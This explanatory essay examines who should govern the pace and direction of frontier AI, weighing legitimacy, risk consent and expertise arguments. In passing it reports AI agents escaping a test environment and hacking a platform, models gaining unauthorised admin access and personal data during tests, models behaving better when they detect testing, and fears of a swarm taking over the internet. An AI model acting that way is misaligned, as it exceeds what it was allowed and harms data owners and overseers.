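# Who should decide how advanced AI develops: the public, the companies or the president

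## Which decisions are in dispute and who makes them now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, and so far they have mostly decided for themselves how fast to improve them and what to make them do. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that the industry was going too fast and called for it to ease its pace. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, agreed within hours. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, replied "Dario is right". The three competitors agreed that the speed of AI needs to be controlled, but this did not settle who should control it.

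### What the company heads and their employees asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted companies to take enough time over each advance to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He did not ask for a halt. One reason for his proposal was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), which had made progress drastically faster since the summer. The other was an incident that came to light in July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the internet.

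His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators employee-level access to check whether it was keeping its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI in the reply reprinted in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). The second step was "democratic coordination", in which frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. The third was "global coordination", in which the United States and other democracies would try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, as far as possible and with due attention to whether anyone could verify compliance.

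In Amodei's second step, "democratic" refers only to where the companies are, not to how they would choose the limit. He gives voters no part in that choice. Elsewhere in the essay he writes that society must have a say in how the technology is used, and he counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of a slower pace, but that time would not itself give the public power to decide.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, read the whole plan as a request that the industry regulate itself. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and backs the requirement with heavy fines. This seems right about a voluntary scheme but less fair to Amodei's text, which calls on governments to make the other companies match Anthropic's commitment. His sequel, *We Must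 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), goes further and sets out principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Some critics think this is still far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the US government tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

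Staff of the frontier companies went public before their bosses did, releasing an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and 1,324 in the version that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They wanted the means to slow down later but took no position on slowing down now, which probably helps explain why both OpenAI and Anthropic could endorse the letter. Landemore and Tang therefore overstate it somewhat when they describe it as a call for Washington to back an international slowdown.

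The letter is only partial evidence of opinion inside the companies. A rough count on its first day, based on LinkedIn headcounts, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's founders. So a good number of those who know the technology best want the option of a slowdown, but the views of the 96% of staff who had not signed are unknown.

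### Pace and direction

All of these appeals concern the pace of AI development, meaning how fast companies train and release more capable systems, including whether to slow down or pause. Direction is a separate matter that covers what companies build AI systems to do, for whom, and with which values and limits. A country could regulate either one without the other. For example, it could let companies develop AI as fast as they like while fixing by law what their systems may be used for.

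Some of the sharpest complaints against the companies are about the direction of AI development, so slowing it down would not answer them. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that a constant theme of his essays is the need for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. Lovely (2026) replied in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that the aim of the whole enterprise is to replace people with machines, that no one voted for this, and that no one would if given the chance. Lovely cannot know that last prediction to be true, but the objection that no one voted for this would still apply if the machines arrived ten years later.

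Participants often confuse the pace of one company with the pace of the frontier as a whole. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes a post in which David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, told the company heads to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks was talking about the pace of one company, and he is right that no company needs permission to slow itself. The employees' letter was about the pace of the whole frontier, which keeps advancing if one developer holds back and its rivals do not. Nobody at present decides that pace. It results from the choices of several companies, and of the two governments behind them, each made in response to what the others are doing.

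What would get them to slow down depends on the kind of game they are in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the others do. In such a game, a promise to slow down is worthless unless somebody enforces it. Landemore and Tang think the situation is closer to a stag hunt, in which each hunter would rather share a stag than catch a hare alone, and goes after the hare only for fear that another hunter is about to do so. If they are right, the players need a way to verify that the others are holding back, and a witness they all trust, more than they need coercion. But their argument depends on their assertion that a shared slowdown is worth more to each player than a temporary lead. A company about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was in September,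 might prefer the lead.

### Five decisions and who makes them today

"How AI develops" is really a bundle of decisions, and the present division of power is not the same for all of them.

Developers decide whether to train a stronger model. No federal statute deals specifically with AI safety, and a company with the money and the chips needs no licence to begin. It can also stop when it likes. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, but OpenAI made that decision itself. It is harder for several companies to agree to train more slowly, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, reports that the companies call this the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. She argues that the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 between Trump and the heads of the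 AI companies, lets the administration approve the cooperation it likes while keeping the threat of antitrust enforcement for any slowdown it dislikes. If she is right, a company can slow down alone, which does little good, but companies need the administration's tolerance to slow down together.

Companies also decide first when to release a model, but here the government has shown that it can step in. A June 2026 executive order let companies choose whether to submit new models for government review. That month, Garekar reports, the White House banned two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for fear that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had to suspend both for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI later had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers because officials judged its capabilities to be similar.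 The administration used export control law against Anthropic because it had no AI safety law to use. Officials can therefore block a release, but Congress has never set the grounds for doing so.

How much risk to accept is perhaps the most consequential of the five decisions and the one with the least formal process. Developers set their own limits, mostly in safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. These frameworks rest on value judgements that no test of a model can settle. Altman has said that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI can do for them, and he offered this as a difference between OpenAI's approach and Anthropic's. The two companies are therefore making different choices on everyone else's behalf. Austin, who quotes the remark, observes that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.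 Courts and regulators also have a role, but mostly after harm has occurred. Sacks pointed out that a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous liability. Karpf cites the view of Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection and competition agency), that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding the industry liable. The prospect of a lawsuit may well make a developer more careful, but it works poorly for harms so large that no company could pay for them.

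The values a model follows are also in dispute, including what it refuses to do, how it treats contested political questions and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Developers write these values down, Anthropic in a document it calls a constitution and OpenAI in its *Model Spec*, and train their models to follow them. The federal government, as a customer, pressures developers over these choices. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) lists this designation among the administration's clashes with Anthropic. Users can adjust a model's tone and some of its behaviour, but only within limits the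 developer sets.

Hardly anyone has made a decision about who shares the gains. By default, the proceeds go to shareholders, to employees and, through cheaper or better services, to customers, under the corporate and tax law that applies to any other business. The sums may be very large. Karpf notes that Anthropic, as it prepared to go public, spoke of a total market of $30 trillion. Congress could redirect part of the proceeds through taxes, and this is the only one of the five decisions for which it already has well-established tools.

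### Degrees of participation

Public participation covers any way for people outside companies and government to influence a decision, and some forms give them much more power than others. When people are consulted, as in an opinion poll or a public comment period, whoever asked for their views can ignore them. Advisers also have a standing task, access to information, and often a right to some reply. People with a veto can stop a course of action but cannot choose another, while people with the power to decide make the final choice.

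By this measure, the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have invited in are advisers. They can see a great deal and report on it, but they cannot hold a model back. The White House exercised a veto when it suspended Anthropic's models. That veto applied to the release of finished models and would be of little use for choosing what a company builds next.

Ordinary Americans mostly take part by answering polls and voting for the officials who hold the powers above. Even this limited role depends on what they can find out. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, argued that the public and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions without the necessary information, and he wanted developers to disclose more about how they train models and use them internally. Polls record what people think when asked, whereas public deliberation lets them learn about an issue and exchange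 reasons before giving a judgement.

These distinctions matter for judging the arguments. Even if people have a right to be heard about a risk that others impose on them, they may not have a right to set the limit on it. And an objection to letting voters choose the details of a safety test may not weaken the case for letting them refuse the whole project.

### What "democratising AI" means

Companies have long said they are democratising AI, but they usually don't mean giving people a share in decisions. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, in *Democratising AI* (2023), distinguished four meanings of the term. Democratising the use of AI makes it available to more people, for instance through a free chatbot. Democratising its development lets more people build and modify AI systems, which companies can encourage by publishing their models for anyone to download. Democratising profits distributes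 the money from AI more widely. Democratising governance gives more people influence over decisions about AI.

Only governance is at issue here. The four kinds of democratization are easy to confuse because progress on one can look like progress on another, and they can also conflict. A company could give its model away, publish it for others to adapt and donate half its profits to charity, yet still make all those decisions alone, including how much of the gains to share. A public with real power over releases might choose to keep a dangerous model out of general circulation, which would make governance more democratic but use less democratic.

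### Four rival answers

One answer is that the companies should decide, since they understand the systems best and, as Sacks told them, are free to be as careful as they wish. A second is that the president should decide. Trump responded to the September calls by saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", in a post that Scribner quotes. A third is that the legislature should decide, since it can bind both companies and presidents, and some companies now say they want something like this. In June 2026 OpenAI wrote that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A fourth is that the public should take part directly. Landemore and Tang propose doing this through a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and national governments, in which randomly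 selected people hear evidence and deliberate.

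## Whether the public is owed a say in the risks of AI

People who know little about AI may still have a right to help decide what happens with it. Legitimacy, the right of a decision-maker to decide for others, is separate from the quality of the decision. A man who repaints his neighbour's house may pick a better colour than she would have, but the choice was hers. The argument from legitimacy goes like this:

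1. Frontier AI puts serious risks on people who did not choose them.
2. People who bear serious risks that others create have a right to a say in whether to take them.
3. They have no such say over frontier AI now.
4. Therefore more people should take part in decisions about frontier AI.

### The risks the companies describe

Developers themselves supply much of the evidence for premise 1. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". About 94 of the roughly 300 pages set out risks to the business, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. These risks include autonomous systems that could do harm at scale with no human involved, and a catastrophe so costly that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it. The insurance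 risk matters because people who impose risks without asking normally pay for the damage, and Anthropic concedes that nobody may be able to.

Lawyers draft risk factors broadly because investors find it harder to sue over a loss that the company warned them about, so the passage is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But it is consistent with what people at Anthropic say when securities law doesn't require them to disclose risks. Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, put the probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). Another of its researchers quit in September, warning that frontier labs are "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How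 do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Nobody can check these estimates against a track record, and people who chose to work on AI safety are not a random sample.

Premise 1 does not depend on those numbers being right, though, and some smaller harms have already happened. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed system settings and accessed the personal information of someone who had presumably never agreed to be part of a test. Anthropic also admits that, as it competes to build the best models, their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

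Altman's October remark that the world should accept "some bad things happening" is milder in context. He meant hacks, scams and misuse, and he would not give up the benefits of AI for a promise that none of these would occur. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, adds that Altman excluded the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI. He was arguing against people who think AI is so dangerous that a single lab should hold it and share out the gains, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". It is therefore unfair to quote him as asking anyone to accept a chance of extinction. His remark still supports premise 1, because a pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-assisted scam may get little from the technology, and Altman is accepting that loss on her behalf.

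### Where a right to a say would come from

The best-known defence of Premise 2 is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should help make it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition about what democracy is for: people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are at the mercy of forces they barely control.

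It is hard to work out who is affected. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), pointed out that this depends on what the voters decide, which in turn depends on who the voters are. He avoided this circularity by counting everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda might affect, and he accepted that virtually everyone in the world should therefore have a vote on virtually everything. This does not work for most political decisions, because it gives a Norwegian a vote on parking in Ohio and provides no way to decide where one electorate should end and another begin. The risk of extinction is an unusual case in which the principle is easy to apply, because it affects everybody, however "affected" is defined.

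Defenders of the principle also disagree about how much of a say each person should get. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö contrasts giving everyone an equal chance to take part with giving people influence in proportion to their stake. He thinks the second fits better if democracy is a way of adding up interests. Angell and Huseby (2020) also defend proportional weights in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*. On their view, people would get roughly equal votes in a decision that might kill everyone, but translators would get extra weight in a decision about AI translation. The right electorate for deciding how fast AI develops may therefore differ from the right one for deciding its direction.

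A second defence of premise 2 starts from the claim that it is wrong to endanger other people. This can't mean that people have a right never to bear a risk they didn't choose, because such a right would forbid driving, which puts every pedestrian at some risk. Robert Nozick raised this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* in 1974. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving roughly meets this test, because most pedestrians also use cars, the same rules bind everyone, and drivers carry insurance. Frontier AI meets it much less well, because a handful of companies create the risk, nobody else can expose them to anything similar in return, and insurers may be unable to cover it. The benefits may be large and widely shared enough to make the arrangement good for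 everyone, but the companies' word is not enough to establish that. Giving the people at risk a part in the decision is one way to make the arrangement fairer. Strict safety rules might be another, so Hansson's test gives premise 2 only qualified support.

Publicly, at least, the companies rarely deny that people are owed a say in the risks of AI. Altman told a podcaster in August 2026 that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). The dispute is mostly about how people should exercise that control and whether they already do.

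### What say people have now

Taken literally, premise 3 is false, because Americans can vote, sue, comment and buy from other companies. It is more plausible if it means that nobody outside the companies and the administration can reliably change a decision about how much risk to take.

In a 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that philosophers and ethicists had informed the *Model Spec* but that he and the board had the final say. "The person you should hold accountable is me," he said, according to Fortune (2025). Users cannot hold him accountable, because they cannot remove him. He also said that he wanted the model to reflect a weighted average of humanity's moral views, but OpenAI decides how much weight each view gets.

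Anthropic comes closer to the all-affected principle on paper. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of "those materially affected by our conduct" (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). But the people affected get no votes. A trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over whether the board has balanced these interests properly, so everyone else has to rely on the trustees and founders to consider their interests.

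The federal government has not filled the gap with a process of its own either. Austin observes that the White House Accord did not come from a legislative choice, a transparent process or a public vote. She says any replacement must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. The first three premises support a wider say, but they do not show that the public must take part directly, because a legislature could meet Austin's standard.

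### A training run with a 1% chance of killing everyone

Suppose a company estimates that its next training run has a 1% chance of killing every human being, and expects the new system to bring great medical advances otherwise. The expected number of deaths is 1% of 8 billion, or 80 million, which is roughly the toll of the Second World War. But the run will kill either everybody or nobody, and if it kills everybody, no one will be left to compensate or to learn from the mistake.

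The run adds a 1% risk of death for each person, slightly more than the average risk of dying in a normal year. About 60 million people die in a normal year, or 0.75% of the world's population. But a healthy 20-year-old faces far less than the average risk and a 90-year-old far more, so an extra 1% is a drastic increase for the 20-year-old and a modest one for the 90-year-old.

If everyone an AI training run might kill has a right to a say in it, a president's approval is not enough. An election gives a president authority over Americans, but none over the rest of humanity. About 77 million Americans voted for Donald Trump in 2024, which is slightly under 1% of the people the run might kill. Presidents can already start a nuclear war that would kill millions of foreigners, but few people think those foreigners have agreed to it.

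A majority vote of everyone in the world would have a better claim. Nobody can opt out of the result, so some people will have to live with an outcome they opposed. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method of choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, favours neither option in advance and lets a single changed vote break a tie. But if 51% voted yes, they would still be imposing a 1% chance of death on the 3.9 billion people who voted no. The two sides would also differ in what they stood to gain. A patient with a few months to live should accept the gamble if it gives her much better than a 1% chance of a cure, while a healthy child faces the same danger for a benefit that may be decades away. Democracies have sometimes let majorities send unwilling people to their deaths, as in conscription, but they also protect some rights from majority votes, and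 the right to life is an obvious candidate. Requiring two-thirds or three-quarters in favour would reduce the number of people put at risk against their will, but some would remain.

Voting on one run at a time also hides how the risks add up. Ten runs at 1% each carry a combined risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, which is near the bottom of Amodei's range. A majority might approve each run without ever having agreed to the series as a whole.

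If AI development required unanimous consent, nobody could complain of being endangered against their will, but each of 8 billion people would have a veto, so no training run would ever take place. The same rule would block most vaccination programmes and power stations. A worse defect is that it requires no one's consent for stopping. If the medical benefits are real, people would die because of that decision without having consented to it.

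How much this matters depends on what waiting achieves. Say the new system would prevent a tenth of all deaths, or 6 million a year, and five more years of safety research would halve the risk to 0.5%. Waiting would then lead to 30 million deaths that the system could have prevented but save 40 million lives in expectation, so it would be worth it. Waiting seven years for the same improvement would not be, because it would lead to 42 million deaths. If the system could prevent a third of all deaths, waiting would be worth it only for up to two years. If waiting didn't make the run any safer, it would only lead to more deaths. These sums count only people now alive. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a far longer delay. Many philosophers would also give extra weight to the 80 million, because they think killing people is worse than failing to save them.

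None of the three methods settles the matter by itself. Requiring a supermajority of the people at risk to agree seems the most defensible, provided that someone other than the company has checked the 1% figure and there is no safer way to get the same medicines. Even then, the public would be deciding how much danger to accept for how much benefit, and would have to rely on others to estimate both. A right to a say does not establish whether ordinary people are competent to make that kind of decision.

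### Elections and customers

One objection is that the public already has its say through elected governments. Voters chose Trump and the members of Congress, so a decision by them to leave AI companies alone would be democratic. On this view, activists who disagree should try to win the next election instead of creating new bodies to overrule the government.

This objection has considerable merit, but it assumes that elected officials have decided how much risk is acceptable. The White House Accord is one page long. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The Accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight and refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations. The objection would be very strong if Congress had debated the danger and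 voted to leave the companies free. But elected officials have mostly passed the decision back to the companies, so the objection is better as an argument for Congress to act than as a defence of the present arrangement.

Another objection is that customers who think a developer reckless can already buy from a more careful one or from nobody. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, replies that someone can pick freely from what a screen offers and still have "very little influence over who decides which options appear there". The market also fails here because buyers don't bear all the consequences of their purchases. A training run endangers people who have never bought anything from the company, and a few rich customers can pay for it whatever everyone else does. Purchases are a more reasonable guide to choices about AI's direction that affect only the user,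 such as a chatbot's tone.

### Himmelreich's case against more participation

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) makes five objections to the idea that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI. He argues that the call for participation rests on weak grounds because it does not answer a real demand for legitimacy. In his view, participation also duplicates existing institutions and uses up resources in ways that create new injustices. He considers it morally short-sighted because it can overlook important problems, and the wrong kind of response to the injustices that led people to call for it. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive parts of government.

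Public consultation takes time, and people with money, education and flexible jobs have more of it to give. A company that consulted the public about every design choice might hear mainly from the people who already had the most influence, and a better-funded regulator could do more for everyone else. For example, a law against discrimination, with an agency to enforce it, would probably do more than many public workshops to make banks' loan-screening software fair.

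In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight arguments against democratising AI that look plausible but in their view rest on misconceptions. They want people to stop dismissing the idea too early, though they grant that it may well have drawbacks. Their reply therefore answers some objections to public participation without proving that its benefits outweigh those drawbacks.

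Himmelreich's objections vary in strength when applied to the legitimacy argument. People usually demand legitimacy from those who rule over others, as a state does, and a firm that sells scheduling software rules over nobody. But no one can decline the risk of the 1% run, which makes the company's decision more like an act of government than a sale. The duplication objection was also easier to make in January 2022, before frontier AI became a matter of national security, and it is weak in a country that still has no federal statute on AI safety. The burden of participation is a strong reason not to involve the public in thousands of small decisions but a very weak reason not to involve it in a few enormous ones. Anyone who accepts the legitimacy argument can still support his preferred remedy, because an agency that answers to elected legislators can give the public a say without asking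 people to attend meetings.

### Which public

The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If everyone at risk has a right to a say, even a perfect American process would leave out about 96% of them. Fung and Gray, two scholars of democracy, describe the general problem that people feel entitled to a say in another state's decisions when those decisions profoundly affect them, but democracy is tied to territory and gives them no way to have one.

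More democracy in one country does not guarantee fairer treatment of people elsewhere. By headcount, 340 million Americans represent humanity better than seven founders and some trustees do, but they may not protect foreigners any better. Americans would collect much of the income and military advantage from leading in AI, while everyone would share the risk of extinction. A majority that faithfully represented Americans could therefore choose a gamble that is reasonable for them and bad for Bangladeshis.

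This objection limits what a US process can authorise more than what it can forbid. American voters may refuse a dangerous run without asking anyone abroad, because refusing keeps their own companies from endangering others. Approving one would put people in other countries at risk. The distinction is not perfect, because sick people abroad also lose if the medicines never come. It does suggest that a US process could set a minimum level of caution on its own, and that allowing less caution would need agreement from other countries or a body like the international assembly that Landemore and Tang propose.

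Even a worldwide vote would leave out many of the people affected. About 30% of people alive are under 18, and they have the most years to lose. Future generations cannot vote, and philosophers disagree about whether extinction wrongs the people it prevents from existing. Someone would have to speak for children, and perhaps for future generations, so some people would still be deciding for others, though on a smaller scale.

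### A ban until the public agrees

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Superintelligence here means AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task, whereas US agencies now write "super intelligence" in place of "AI". The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

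The signatories were unusually mixed. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, mentions the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio alongside Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Over 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered the Statement. In effect, they were endorsing the legitimacy argument with the burden of proof reversed. Public indifference currently favours companies, because they may go ahead unless somebody stops them, but under the Statement it would leave the ban in place.

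Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who had worked in the Trump White House, objected that nobody could put this into practice without doing something terrible. Unless every country joined in, someone would build superintelligence anyway, and a global body strong enough to stop them would itself be dangerous. He also could not see how research would continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), collects the replies. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, argued that people could rightly demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Mowshowitz, who signed, reads the Statement as a ban only on actions with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence, which would leave ordinary AI development alone. These replies justify signing a statement of principle, but they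 leave open how a government would know when to lift the ban.

The Statement does not define "strong public buy-in", and neither does a later declaration, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, which repeats the phrase. The institute has itself interpreted polling loosely. It published a US survey in which 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, although someone might reject the status quo for many other reasons. His colleague Anthony Aguirre complained that no developer had asked humanity whether this was OK, and added "We did", but the institute had surveyed only Americans.

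If a favourable poll were enough, companies could meet the condition by advertising. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, recalls hearing there that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI", or people would be angry and not let it be built. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that AI could try to manipulate humans, so a developer's own product might help produce the approval the developer needs. An act of Congress would be harder to obtain in these ways and would bind the companies, but a bare majority in one country's legislature hardly counts as "strong". Amendments to the US Constitution need more support. By the usual route, two-thirds of both houses of Congress must propose them and three-quarters of the states must ratify them. Support on that scale, together with the agreement of other countries, would be closer to satisfying the all-affected principle. People would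 also need to approve a particular system with a published estimate of its risks, because liking AI in general does not mean consenting to a 1% chance of death.

One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met such conditions. Very few have had to, but in 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start up a nuclear power station the country had already built. They rejected it by 50.5% to 49.5%, and it never opened. The Statement would give the public that kind of veto but no power to overrule the scientists. A run with a 1% chance of killing everyone would presumably fail the safety condition, so even a unanimous public could not approve it.

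## Whether ordinary people can judge these questions

Airline passengers bear the risk of a bad landing, but few of them would want to vote on how to fly the plane. The expertise objection to public participation is that frontier AI is a similar case, and that people would be safer leaving it to those who understand it:

1. Good decisions about frontier AI depend on difficult technical questions.
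2. Most people know little about these questions and have little reason to learn.
3. Some mistakes would be irreversible.
4. Therefore people who understand the technology should make the decisions.

Premise 1 has plenty of support. To judge whether a model is safe to release, someone has to know what its developer tested, whether the model might have detected that it was being tested and behaved better as a result, and what an attacker could do by retraining it. Premise 2 rests on what economists call rational ignorance. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. A voter who spent a month studying AI would almost certainly get the same government as if she hadn't. Premise 3 matters because democracies usually correct their mistakes at the next election, but nobody can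 take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

The objection that ordinary people lack technical knowledge also applies to politicians. Few members of Congress could answer the technical questions, and most presidents could not either, so anyone who accepts the objection should want engineers in charge.

### Dahl's reply to the guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl used "guardianship" to mean rule by those thought to know best, without control by the people they rule. He traced the idea to Plato and Confucius, and thought nuclear weapons were the best modern argument for it, because few policies are so complex and none could harm so many people. In a 1953 essay that Arms Control Wonk (2016) excerpts, he called it "scarcely debatable" that democratic processes were not working effectively for atomic energy policy. But in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he argued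 that rule by guardians would be worse.

In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from that book, Dahl (1985) replies that decisions about nuclear weapons are moral as well as technical. Someone can know how a warhead works without knowing whether a country may strike first, which targets are permissible or when it would be better to surrender. He asks his audience to choose between two strategies. The first has a substantial chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came it would kill virtually every American. The second is considerably less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of Americans. Dahl says there can be no expert answer. If, for example, the chance of war were 10% under the first strategy and 30% under the second, the expected toll would be 10% of the population under the first and 7.5% under the second. Someone who wants the fewest expected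 deaths should then prefer the second, although it makes war three times as likely, while someone who above all wants to avoid a war should prefer the first. Physicists can help to estimate the numbers, but their training gives them no special authority to choose between these attitudes to risk.

Dahl also doubted that experts know as much about the factual side of these questions as they think. The United States had fitted its missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Critics relying largely on common sense predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, arms control became harder, and the Pentagon eventually suggested that both sides go back to single warheads. He cited a review of forecasting studies in many fields, which found that experts predicted little or no better than laypeople. Even guardians who knew everything might not use their power for the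 public good, and the people could then remove them only by revolution.

This reply is convincing about who should have the final say, but it does not show that voters should settle technical details. Dahl distinguishes guardianship from delegation, in which the people can take the power back. A federal agency staffed by AI specialists would not be a guardian as long as Congress could overrule it. His argument that a people can learn from its mistakes applies less well to AI, because a mistake with AI could kill everyone. But he adds that undemocratic leaders made the worst blunders of the twentieth century, so the danger of an irreversible mistake is also a reason not to give such leaders control of AI.

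### Brennan's right to competent decisions

Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, without claiming that knowledge gives anyone a right to rule. In a 2011 comment at Econlib, he explains that he argues only against giving power to the incompetent. Dahl's point that experts have no special authority over values does not refute Brennan's argument, because an ignorant majority might have no authority either.

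Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, imagines a jury that ignores the trial, another that relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a man for being a Muslim. He argues that enforcing any of these verdicts would be unjust, even if the defendant happened to be guilty. From this he infers a competence principle that nobody may forcibly take people's life, liberty or property, or significantly alter their prospects, through a decision made incompetently or by an incompetent body. Because elections also have such consequences, and each voter has a share of power over other people, he concludes that only sufficiently competent citizens should be allowed to vote. The Cato Institute describes some ways to put the principle into practice, such as a licence to vote, extra votes for those who pass an exam, or a council of knowledgeable people that could veto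 democratic decisions.

Brennan concedes that epistocracy might itself be unjust, because people could reasonably object to any test of competence, but he thinks it would be less unjust than universal suffrage and would probably have better results. Americans have good reason to be wary of such tests, since southern states used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. Most people who could pass a demanding exam on AI would also be people who work in the industry or hope to, and the dispute is about how much power they should have.

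The competence principle also applies to each decision separately. Brennan says that a jury's excellent record does not excuse it for convicting one man carelessly. Likewise, having brilliant staff would not excuse an AI company for releasing one model in a hurry. Brennan had government coercion in mind, but he defends the principle partly by arguing that it is wrong to expose people to undue risk, and companies can do that too.

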